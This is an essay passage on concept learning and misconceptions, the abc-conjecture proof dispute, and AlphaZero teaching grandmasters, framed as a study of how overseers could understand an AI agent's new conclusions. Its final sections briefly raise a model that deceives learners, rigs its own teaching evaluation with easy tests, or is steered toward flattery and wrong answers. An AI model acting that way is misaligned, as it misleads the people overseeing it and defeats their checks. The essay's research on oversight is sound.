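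Andrea diSessa, a physicist who turned to education research, doubts that beginners have a framework to replace. He thinks intuition consists of many small pieces, such as "more effort gets more result" or "things die away", which people pick up from experience and use when a situation brings them to mind. Each piece is right in some situations, as when the sound of a bell dies away. He described a university student who correctly explained that only gravity acts on a tossed ball. When he asked what happens at the top, she brought in an upward force that gravity balances there. On this view, a student slowly learns which pieces to use and when, rather than swapping one concept for another, so one contradiction or one good explanation won't be enough.

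The Pittsburgh answers partly support diSessa. If students had a consistent belief that the more active or heavier object pushes harder, they should apply it every time. After the course, 39% made this mistake about a truck hitting a car and 48% about a car pushing a truck while speeding up, but only 19% made it when the car pushed the truck at a steady speed. Small changes to the situation therefore seem to bring out different ideas. But belief in a force in the direction of motion remained common in the questions about the puck, the channel and the rope, which looks more like a single misunderstanding. Because these are group percentages, we would have to compare each student's answers across questions to find out whether individual students have consistent ideas.

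The three accounts are easier to combine than the disagreements between Posner, Chi and diSessa suggest. A student could have a fairly stable idea of force as stuff, pieced together from everyday experience, and have no reason to be unhappy with it. The accounts disagree about when an explainer has finished. For Posner and Chi, this is when the learner has adopted the new concept or category. If diSessa is right, the explainer has to check that the learner uses the new idea in many unfamiliar situations.

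### Old ideas under new ones

Even people who answer correctly may still have the old idea. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked what happens to an intuitive theory when someone learns the scientific one. According to Scientific American, in the version of the study published in 2012, they had 150 college students judge 200 statements as true or false. Science and intuition agreed on half the statements, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", and disagreed on the other half, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun".

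Students were slower and less accurate on the second kind. Shtulman and Young illustrate this in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* with "bubbles have weight", which people take longer to verify than "bricks have weight". Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction* quotes Shtulman's conclusion that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions".

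Strange wording probably doesn't fully explain why people take longer to judge "bubbles have weight", because a similar delay appears when the wording stays the same. Adults asked whether a wooden ball or a lead ball is more likely to float take longer to answer correctly when the wooden ball is large and the lead one small. They know that size does not settle the matter, yet the large ball apparently still looks like the one that should sink. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* summarizes brain-imaging studies which found that areas involved in suppressing a response are more active when people reason about counterintuitive science. These findings fit too, but they are weaker evidence because those areas are active in many other tasks.

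Intuitive theories seem to persist long after people learn the science. Shtulman and a co-author compared 104 adults aged about 20 with 48 aged about 65 on topics from fractions to germs. The older group was as accurate as the younger one, but their intuitive theories had survived for more than four decades after they learned the science. Maries and Singh also found that six of 25 first-year graduate students in physics thought that a car pushing a truck while speeding up exerts more force on the truck than the truck exerts on it. Most of them were teaching introductory classes at the time.

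This complicates the experiment that would test the strong claim by looking for someone who understands a conclusion but still holds the old concept. If nearly everyone keeps the old concept in some form, its presence shows very little. The researchers would have to find out which concept a person reasons with, and a delay of a fraction of a second isn't enough to establish that. Kuhn's comparison with bilinguals also fits better than his comparison with the duck-rabbit, because the learner has two ways of thinking and has to hold one back.

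Students tend to fall back on their intuitions under pressure, and an overseer might do the same. Someone who has learned an agent's new concept and uses it well when there is time to think might revert to the old one when rushing through fifty decisions. That would be hard to notice, because the old concept would still feel natural and would give the right answer most of the time.

### When a short text is enough

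The evidence so far suggests that people need a term or more to learn a new concept and never quite lose the old one, but short texts can also correct misconceptions. In a refutation text, the writer states a common misconception, says that it is wrong and gives the correct account. One on the tossed ball might read: "Many people think a thrown ball carries an upward force from the hand. It does not. The hand stops pushing when the ball leaves it, and after that only gravity acts."

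Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, combined 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants and found that readers of refutation texts outscored comparison groups by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 66% of the comparison group. In *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) also found that refutation texts had a consistent advantage over other texts in controlled experiments, and none of the factors they examined made it larger or smaller.

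For comparison, active teaching in science, engineering and mathematics courses raises scores on identical or equivalent tests by about 0.47 standard deviations over lecturing. A page of text probably doesn't achieve nearly as much as redesigning a whole course. The test results are hard to compare because a course test covers everything students learned over several months, while a test on a refutation text can concentrate on the one misconception the text has just corrected.

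There is less evidence on how long the benefit lasts. In one experiment, people who read a refutation text still endorsed fewer misconceptions two weeks later than people who read an ordinary text. Readers who reported more surprise also tended to revise their beliefs more, which fits Posner's idea that people first have to become dissatisfied with their existing concepts. Two weeks is a long time for a text that takes a few minutes to read, but much shorter than the four decades over which Shtulman found that intuitions survive.

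It also matters what the misconception is about. Schroeder and Kucera's example of a refutation text corrects the belief that the peregrine falcon is still on the American list of endangered species, which it left in 1999. A reader who believes this has all the concepts needed to understand the correction and is only missing a fact. Shtulman (2014), in *Science v. Intuition*, distinguishes discoveries that fit what people already think, such as a new planet, from those that need a new way of thinking, such as the earth's motion round the sun. The falcon correction is of the first kind. Researchers have also tried refutation texts on energy and tides, which are harder, but an average over all these topics doesn't show how well the texts work when the correction conflicts with the reader's concepts.

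A reader may stop agreeing that a thrown ball carries an upward force and still think a force of motion acts on the puck. To show that a short text had changed readers' concept of force, researchers would have to test them on unfamiliar situations, several months later and under time pressure. If readers passed, adding steps to an explanation would be enough to teach the concept, because the text above uses only words that any beginner knows. The strong claim would then be false for force, which physics teachers find hard to teach.

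The writer of a refutation text must also know which misconception to refute. Maries and Singh asked 30 physics instructors to pick the wrong answer that students would choose most often on each question. For the tossed ball, 47% picked the fading upward force. Only 16% of the graduate students did, although most of them taught beginners every week. Instructors who had recently taught introductory mechanics did no better overall than those who had not, and some found it hard to think about the questions from a student's point of view. An AI agent could draw on thousands of recorded wrong answers and might predict a listener's misconceptions better than these instructors did. But such records exist only for conclusions that people have already tried and failed to understand, so there would be none for an agent's new conclusion.

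## Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed to have proved the abc conjecture. He maintains that his critics have misunderstood the proof, and they maintain that it fails. A physics teacher can be certain that a student who denies that only gravity acts on a tossed ball has misunderstood, but number theorists have had no such certainty in this dispute.

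The conjecture concerns sums of whole numbers with no common factor, and the primes that divide those numbers. Take 3 + 125 = 128. Since 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, the only primes that divide any of the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5. Their product is 30, much less than 128, which is unusual. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, and their product is 330. The full conjecture, as given in O'Neil's *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012), is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such sums a + b = c have c greater than d to the power 1 + ε, where d is the product of the primes that divide a, b or c. Our first example is one of these sums for ε = 0.4, because 30^1.4 is about 117, but not for ε = 0.5, because 30^1.5 is about 164.

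### Keeping two copies of the numbers apart

Mochizuki presented his proof in four papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. The published papers fill 719 pages and build on many earlier ones. Readers have to learn about Hodge theaters, prime-strips, log-shells and many other concepts found only in his work. Live Science's *'Alien's language' problem that stumped mathematicians for decades*, from 2025, gives about 20 as the number of people who understand the theory to any extent.

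Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, introduces the central idea through powers. Squaring every whole number preserves multiplication but not addition. For example, 3 × 4 = 12 becomes 9 × 16 = 144, which is true, but 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 9 + 16 = 49, which is false. Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and matches each number in one copy with its Nth power in the other. This matching preserves products but not sums, so he has to treat the copies as distinct.

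If the method works, it limits how large certain numbers can be. Each sum a + b = c determines an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, and the curve has a height, which measures the size of the numbers involved. Taking Nth powers multiplies a height h by N. Suppose Mochizuki could show that the heights on the two sides of the match differ by at most C. Then Nh ≤ h + C, so h ≤ C/(N − 1). With N = 11 and C = 50, for instance, the height could be at most 5. If C is small enough relative to d, the abc conjecture follows.

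The hard part is comparing sizes across a match that does not respect addition. Theorem 3.11 of the third paper describes a procedure that uses only what the two copies share. This procedure can't recover the Nth-power object exactly, so it gives a range of possible versions. In Corollary 3.12, Mochizuki then claims that the original object, before taking powers, is no larger than a region containing all these versions. That would be obvious if the original were the same size as one of the versions. The dispute is about whether Mochizuki has given a reason to think it is.

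### The objection and the reply

Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist at Bonn, had raised the problem before he met Mochizuki to discuss it. According to *Latest on abc* (Woit, 2017), Scholze had no trouble with the many results whose proof is just a remark that they follow from the definitions, because the missing arguments were easy. He got stuck at Corollary 3.12, where Mochizuki supposedly gave the details. Some of the experts he asked didn't understand it either. Others claimed to, but could not explain it or would not admit that it needed more explanation.

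In March 2018 Scholze and his colleague Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto with Mochizuki and Yuichiro Hoshi, who works on the theory with him. Scholze and Stix then published a report comparing two ways of carrying sizes between copies of the real number line. One leaves sizes unchanged, and the other multiplies them by the average of the first several squares, which for five squares is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25)/5 = 11. Making the two agree would require loosening the inequality so much that it could no longer prove the abc conjecture. Scholze and Stix concluded that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

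Mochizuki replied that their simplification of the theory treats several objects as identical when they have to be kept distinct. In *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (2021), he calls critics who regard the extra copies as unnecessary the "redundant copies school".

A defender of relativity could say much the same to a Newtonian who finds a contradiction on Beth's train. So we should expect critics who identify the copies with each other to run into contradictions whether Mochizuki's proof is right or wrong. We therefore can't tell which it is from the contradiction that Scholze and Stix found.

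### What an outsider could look for

Testing predictions settled the matter of Herschel's comet, but it is little use here. A counterexample to the conjecture would refute the proof, but finding many examples consistent with it would not support the proof, because a true conjecture can have a faulty proof.

Counting supporters is not much better. Most people who accept the proof have worked with Mochizuki or studied under people close to him. We would expect this if the theory takes years to learn and they are the ones who have spent that time, but also if people who doubt the theory stop studying it early, so only believers remain.

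Mathematicians define each new term from older ones, as they do "prime", whereas "simultaneous" already had a meaning that conflicted with its meaning in relativity. However strange a Hodge theater is, its definition must ultimately rest on concepts that every mathematician has. The abc conjecture itself uses only school arithmetic. The strong claim, that some conclusions can be reached only by changing concepts, therefore can't excuse a missing step in a proof. Mochizuki's supporters warn newcomers not to rely on their existing intuitions, and they may be right that this habit slows people down. But if the proof is correct, somebody should be able to write out the disputed step so that a reader with the wrong intuitions could still check it.

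In O'Neil's view, written three months after the papers appeared, a proof is a social construct, so whoever claims one has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it. Her argument addresses who should do the work but not whether the proof is correct, and three months is very little time for a theory of this size. Mochizuki sees a vicious cycle. Experts won't study hundreds of pages without a clear summary that gives them confidence in the result, while he thinks only detailed study brings real understanding. When he tells them that the logic is very simple, they feel insulted. Both positions are reasonable, which may be why the dispute lasted so long.

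### Workshops, a longer exposition and a journal

The first attempts to break this cycle were mostly more explanation, including international workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford from 2015. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist at the University of California, San Diego, recalls in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that many people with no previous exposure to the theory made a concerted effort at Oxford, even presenting Mochizuki's earlier papers to one another. He found the workshop very enlightening, but it did not lead to a breakthrough.

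Go Yamashita, another Kyoto mathematician, wrote his own account of the proof, about 400 pages long. His version of Theorem 3.11 takes six pages to state, and its entire proof is that it "follows from the definitions". Woit calculated that a reader had to get through either 350 pages of Yamashita or nearly 500 of Mochizuki to reach this point. By December 2017, Mochizuki had also greatly expanded a remark on how the corollary follows from the theorem. The added material may have helped readers with the definitions, but Scholze and Stix, the best-known critics, were still stuck at the same step in March 2018.

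Publication changed few minds. Mochizuki submitted the papers to *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, a journal based at his own institute. The journal accepted them in 2020 and published them in 2021. Woit had pointed out in 2017 that Mochizuki was its editor-in-chief, which invites suspicion even if he took no part in the review. A larger problem is that referees work in confidence, so other mathematicians can't see the explanation that satisfied them.

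As a result, Corollary 3.12 has been published as a theorem in a peer-reviewed journal, while nLab, an online reference work for mathematicians, lists it as a conjecture and treats Scholze and Stix's refutation as settled. *Eine neue Geometrie*, an article in the German science magazine Spektrum, reports that most of the field regards the abc conjecture as still open and Mochizuki's theory as faulty.

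If an outsider learned the theory on their own, that would be good evidence that it can be learned. Zhou Zhongpeng, a software engineer who had left a doctorate in graph theory, studied it in his spare time and within five months wrote a paper refining and applying it. According to Live Science, his work would, if correct, prove most cases of a generalized form of Fermat's Last Theorem. He sent it to Mochizuki and to Ivan Fesenko, a prominent supporter of the theory, who was impressed and invited him to Westlake University in China. But Zhou's paper relies on the theory's results, so it can't confirm them, and the people who praised his understanding already believed in the proof. His case would be stronger evidence if he could explain the proof of Corollary 3.12 to a sceptic.

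### Trying to write the step in Lean

Computers can check a proof without relying on anyone's authority. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer checks every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A proof's length is less of an obstacle than it used to be. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that in 2026 an AI system turned Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. But mathematicians had long accepted Wiles's proof and could explain how it worked. To translate the proof of Corollary 3.12, a person or program must know what the disputed step is.

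In 2023 the mathematician Fumiharu Kato began organizing a team to find out. The team, Project LANA (2026), has five core members, including Hoshi, from Mochizuki's side, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led a successful effort to check a theorem of Scholze's in Lean. One of its backers is Nobuo Kawakami, who in 2023 offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential defect in the theory. The team has committed to neutrality.

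Hoshi spent more than a year explaining the theory to the others, much of it at intensive meetings in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. In March 2026 he acknowledged that many of them still felt there was an insurmountable wall between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and regretted that he had not fully done his job.

By July 2026 the team had reduced the obstacle to a single equation between two scales relating one real number line to another. The first scale is set up directly from the original object. The second uses the procedure of Theorem 3.11 and depends on the choice of a set, S. The team believes that if the two scales agree for some suitable S, then Corollary 3.12 follows, and with it the abc conjecture. It has not proved that such an S exists, but it does not claim that the problem is unsolvable.

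The team also re-examined the 2018 objection and agrees with Scholze and Stix that their two ways of carrying sizes conflict, and that correcting for this would ruin the inequality. Mochizuki had accepted that such a conflict arises within a single number system. But as the team understands his argument, it never compares sizes across the match. It calculates the size of one object in two ways on the same side, so the conflict alone does not show that the argument is flawed. Kedlaya goes further and attributes the apparent inconsistency to a miscommunication. Mochizuki therefore seems to have been at least partly right that his critics attacked a simplified version of his proof.

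Many members of the team think that Mochizuki's original paper does not contain a proof that could be formalized, though they did not all agree. They also found that one of his key properties needs a better definition. It requires two prime-strips to be "linked", but if this only means that some exact match between them exists, any two prime-strips meet the requirement. A reader could spend years trying to grasp the idea behind such a word without realizing that it lacks a precise definition.

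This seems to me the best evidence so far that unfamiliar concepts are not the only obstacle to understanding the proof. The team wanted to understand it, had time and a willing teacher, and learned enough of the theory to restate much of it in simpler terms, but still stopped at the same step as Scholze. They had set out to examine that step because it was controversial, so they did not reach it entirely independently. They also describe their collective knowledge as immature and took many earlier results on trust, so they may still be missing something that Hoshi and Mochizuki can see.

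Mochizuki became interested in Lean in 2025 and now sees it mainly as a way to communicate. He hopes that a precise record of his logic will prevent misinterpretation. His group has outlined the last part of the argument in Lean, and he claims that the outline captures the logic in a form nobody can negate. But the code starts from an intermediate statement, which he calls 3.11.5 and which does not appear in the original papers. A computer can confirm that the corollary follows from this statement without showing that the statement is true, so any gap may now lie in the assumptions. The LANA team discussed the code with Mochizuki's side and also found that many parts were still unexplained. Mochizuki says the work is early in the first of five stages, and he does not consider the code ready for the public.

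The work on Lean also led him to identify a concept that he thinks many readers lacked. His theory depends on treating a construction as an algorithm that applies in the same way to different objects. He was surprised that Lean's standard library had no formal treatment of the set theory needed to express this in general, and he took this as a sign of how unfamiliar the idea was. But after consulting Lean experts, he concluded that the language's ordinary commands would probably be enough for the disputed parts. If so, the missing concept can be defined, and a longer explanation should be able to supply it.

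Another possibility is that the proof has a real gap that new concepts could fill. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) claims that this is the case. He agrees with Mochizuki that arithmetic exists in many distinct versions, but thinks the theorem Mochizuki relied on gives no quantitative way to produce them. Joshi offers his own theory, with Mochizuki's as a special case. Other mathematicians have criticized such reconstructions as well.

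If an agent insists that its overseer has misunderstood, the overseer could ask it for one precise statement, in terms both sides accept, that would settle the disagreement if someone proved it. The LANA team worked out such a statement for itself. Providing one doesn't show that the agent is right, but it gives the overseer something to check besides their own feeling of understanding.

Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician who has worked in Kyoto since 2019, is organizing an international research year for 2027 and 2028. He finds many of the theory's concepts useful, but he wants to bring a wider group together around approaches that don't depend on the disputed parts. He told Spektrum that discussion is difficult because the situation has a social side as well as a mathematical one. If participants use some of Mochizuki's concepts to prove a result that others can confirm by familiar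 methods, sceptics will have a reason to learn those concepts, even if Corollary 3.12 remains unproved.

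## Chess grandmasters learning concepts from AlphaZero

Nobody has an independent way to check Mochizuki's proof, so it is hard to tell whether his critics lack a concept or have found a gap. This is easier to judge in chess, where programs have beaten the best human players for decades. When a strong program picks a move that looks pointless to a grandmaster, the grandmaster has probably missed something. Researchers can then try to teach the grandmaster the missing idea and see whether it helps.

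AlphaZero is an interesting teacher because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. DeepMind built it from a neural network, which estimates which moves are promising and who will probably win, and a search procedure, which uses these estimates to explore continuations and choose a move. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025.

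### Finding a concept in the network

For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues searched mostly in a layer with 16,384 activations. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, represented by a list of weights, one for each activation. To measure how strongly the concept is present in a position, you multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. In a toy layer with three activations, the weights (3, −1, 0) give a score of 6 to a position with activations (2, 0, 5) and 0 to one with activations (1, 3, 5).

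Researchers can find such weights for a concept that people already label, such as king safety. Schut and colleagues wanted unlabelled concepts, so they started from AlphaZero's choices. In any position, its search rates one line of play above others. If a single concept explains that choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line. They therefore had a computer find weights that score the chosen line at least as high as the worse one at every step, or at most as high for plans that succeed by avoiding something. Many sets of weights would meet these conditions, so they took the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most weights to zero. (The formula as written would allow every weight to be zero, so they presumably also required a minimum difference.) They tested the method on strategic themes that chess players already know, and the conditions held for about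 92% of held-out examples.

Many of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar. To favour ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, Schut and colleagues only used positions where two versions of the program, one considerably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than one in five of the concept's positions. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

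Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with the best moves supplied, improved much less than students trained on positions illustrating one concept. But the second group also got better at random positions, so they may have learned something broader than that concept.

The remaining filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In the main layer, activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its weights more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

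A concept that passes the test is missing from grandmasters' games, but grandmasters may still know it and, for example, think it too risky to use. The comparison also relies on AlphaZero's own network, which learned from games like AlphaZero's and may represent them in more detail than grandmasters' games.

To illustrate a concept, the researchers looked for other positions where the same weights scored AlphaZero's preferred line above a worse one at every step. Each position became a puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. Some puzzles were poor illustrations. In one endgame, several other moves were as good as AlphaZero's, so a player could learn little from its choice.

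### Four players, thirteen concepts

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all won world titles. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they attempted four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's move and the main lines it had calculated. In the third, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The published scores don't identify the players.

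| Grandmaster | Correct in the first phase | Correct in the third phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than chance alone would usually produce, but by a much smaller margin than it would be if the published standard error were right.

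The trial had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might expect the answer to be a quiet, odd-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players this strong look for unusual ideas anyway. They could have checked by teaching some players with random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they had done with the student networks. They describe the trial only as a proof of concept.

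Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of understanding. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their third-phase comments and then chose another, which counted as wrong. In one endgame, AlphaZero picked a move that forces an immediate draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves also hold the draw and give a human opponent chances to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero chooses moves for play against an opponent as strong as itself, so a player can understand its move and still have good reason not to play it against a human.

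### A bishop that takes a detour

In one first-phase puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero puts it on g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. This gives the same position the grandmaster chose, with Black to move, except that Black has in effect been given an extra move, the pawn push to h6.

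The free move harms Black a little later. In one line that AlphaZero calculated, White's queen captures a pawn in the centre, and Black moves a knight out of the way so that a bishop attacks the queen. White takes the knight, lets the bishop capture the queen, and then takes the bishop. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points and a knight and a bishop together are worth 6, so players learn to avoid this trade. Grandmasters who give up a queen usually do so for an immediate gain, but here White just keeps bringing out pieces. Schut and colleagues report that White is better in the resulting position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and that White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

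Grandmasters know how to provoke a pawn into advancing and know about queen sacrifices, but this player apparently lacked the idea of combining them, by provoking a small weakness now so that a slow queen sacrifice will work later. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the player called the bishop move "clever", because the pawn on h6 makes one of Black's plans less attractive and gives White's pawns something to attack. This explanation uses ordinary chess terms and doesn't mention the queen sacrifice, so the player may have accepted the move without learning the part that Schut and colleagues considered new. The player's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

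### New concepts or new priorities?

Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in what it treats as relevant in a position. It gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and active pieces, and it readily switches from one side of the board to the other. In another puzzle, White's pieces were massed near the black king, and the grandmaster continued the attack with a rook capture that led only to an equal position. AlphaZero played the only move that kept an advantage, bringing the queen back to the first row on its way to the other side of the board. Like the people who never thought of changing a plus sign in the matchstick puzzles, the grandmaster had the necessary concepts but was considering the wrong moves.

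That sounds more like giving known ideas new weights than forming new concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* supports this reading, because it recovers many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. But Schut and colleagues had trouble saying what their new concepts were. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies. The concept may be hard to name because it is new, or because it is a mixture of old ideas that is too complicated to describe.

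The strong claim is also hard to defend in chess because the rules define a winning position as one where White, say, can force checkmate whatever Black does. Anyone who knows the rules understands this definition and could check whether a position meets it, given impossibly many hours. A concept such as a weak pawn saves players most of that work, much as "prime" shortens a proof. A player who overvalues the queen is making a poor judgement, but learning that a queen sacrifice works doesn't contradict what they mean by "queen". Learning to weigh familiar considerations differently can also be difficult. Before a lesson on using extra space while behind in material, one player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle. After the lesson, the player rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle because Black had a reply that tried to keep its extra material.

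The players learned from examples alone, without being told what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Schut and colleagues chose this method because it was simple and avoided the mistakes that a generated explanation might introduce. It resembles Kuhn's account of how students learn scientific terms, by working through one case after another. But no player received an explanation, so the trial can't show that examples work better than words, and a good description might have taught the bishop manoeuvre in a minute.

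### Go after AlphaGo

Players of Go, the East Asian board game, have been learning from programs on a much larger scale. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, move 37 of the second game, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. In 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that after thousands of years of human effort "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong".

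*Computers and chess masters* summarizes work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' individual moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program of the same general type came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones, though we can't tell from this whether they learned faster or just used the program more.

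In the same summary, Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared players who had access to the program with players serving in the Korean army, who did not. The soldiers did not improve significantly, which is good evidence that the program caused the other players' improvement. It is less clear whether those players understood the new moves or memorized them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, in a replay of 300 years of human games, a program like AlphaGo's successor agreed with human players much more often after 2017, but we would expect that in either case.

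Shin and colleagues argue that Go players did more than copy superhuman programs. In a 2023 paper, they found that players' moves became more novel after these programs arrived, and that greater novelty went with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports their view that the programs improve human reasoning and encourage players to innovate. Novelty alone is weak evidence for this, because a copied move is also new if no human had played it before. A better test would measure how much players improved in positions they could not have studied with a program.

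Professional Go players made most of the gain in less than two years, about as long as a few physics courses, whereas Kirwan took about twenty years to give up phlogiston. Professionals work on the game full time, and a program can assess each of their moves immediately. The change may also have been smaller than Ke Jie's remark suggests. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* points out that the shifts in how players open a game look less alien in the context of Go's history. If so, players may have mostly adjusted their judgement of moves they already understood.

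### Words for machine concepts

Players can learn from a program's moves without naming what they have learned, but it is hard to discuss a concept that has no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for the concepts that AI systems use. They think new words would also guard against wishful thinking. In 2017, for instance, researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. A new word would have reminded them that the network's concept might differ from ours.

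It may be possible to describe these concepts in words we already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true of any concept, but say the description could be long and cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time you want to mention one. Despite their paper's title, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary", this supports only the weaker claim that a listener would take longer to understand using existing concepts. They also acknowledge that a word lets us refer to a concept without understanding it.

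A language model, a program that produces text, represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and use it in requests such as "give me a ___ answer". They pair these requests with answers that show the intended concept, then adjust only the new word's embedding until the model tends to produce such answers. For one model, this means training 4,096 numbers, compared with about 3.4 million for a common way of retraining a model's behaviour.

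One of their words was meant to capture what the model Gemma considers a good answer. They had Gemma write several answers to each question and rate them, then trained the word on the best and worst. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good answers. Asking for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe produced a refusal, a kind of answer Gemma often rated lowest. The result is small, but it gives some information about Gemma's standards.

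Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly by training words for seven behaviours, including flattery, wrong answers and one-sentence answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, although the word for long answers closed only 36%. People chose all seven concepts in advance, so the experiment mostly shows that a model can learn human concepts, and doesn't show that people can learn a model's.

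The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant. They tested each description by substituting it for the new word in the request and measuring whether the behaviour stayed the same. Longer descriptions, which another model compiled from the answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average. The best single-word synonym for each word closed only 39% on average, and some synonyms were very strange. For the word that produced one-sentence answers, the model gave "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to a different model, Gemini, reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made the model more flattering. Hewitt and colleagues call these words machine-only synonyms.

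Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), students at Columbia University, tested the method on another model in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. A new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for plain instructions. For answers aimed at children, the new word closed 69% and plain instructions closed 86%. So for concepts that people can already describe, a coined word has little advantage over a sentence. When they asked the model what its new word meant, it sometimes invented words, such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand for everyone. Park and colleagues think the model may have garbled the word they had taught it, so an odd word from a model doesn't necessarily name a concept.

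### Predicting new cases

A description of a concept can work on a model and still mislead a person. Someone who learned that an agent's concept means "lack" would probably expect an answer with something missing. Researchers therefore have to test whether a person has learned a machine concept. The third phase of the chess trial did this by asking players to predict AlphaZero's move in positions they had not seen. Such a test works even if nobody can put the concept into words. People are also less likely to pass it by mistake than to say, sincerely but wrongly, that they understand, as many of Scherr and colleagues' students would have done.

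A stricter test would include cases where the new concept and the nearest familiar one lead to different answers, such as the volcano question for simultaneity. For chess, it should also include positions where AlphaZero plays the ordinary move, because a player who has only learned to expect odd moves would get those wrong. Some learners could study examples and others a verbal description, while a control group studies random positions for the same number of hours.

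*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that could teach such concepts through conversation. It would work out what a player already understands, introduce a concept under a made-up name such as super_chess_37, and design puzzles to suit that player. The paper acknowledges that this approach relies on a cooperative model and would be less suitable where a model might deceive people. The teaching would also be hard to evaluate, because the learner's replies shape the lesson. Having someone else choose the test cases would prevent the model from making its teaching look good by setting easy ones.

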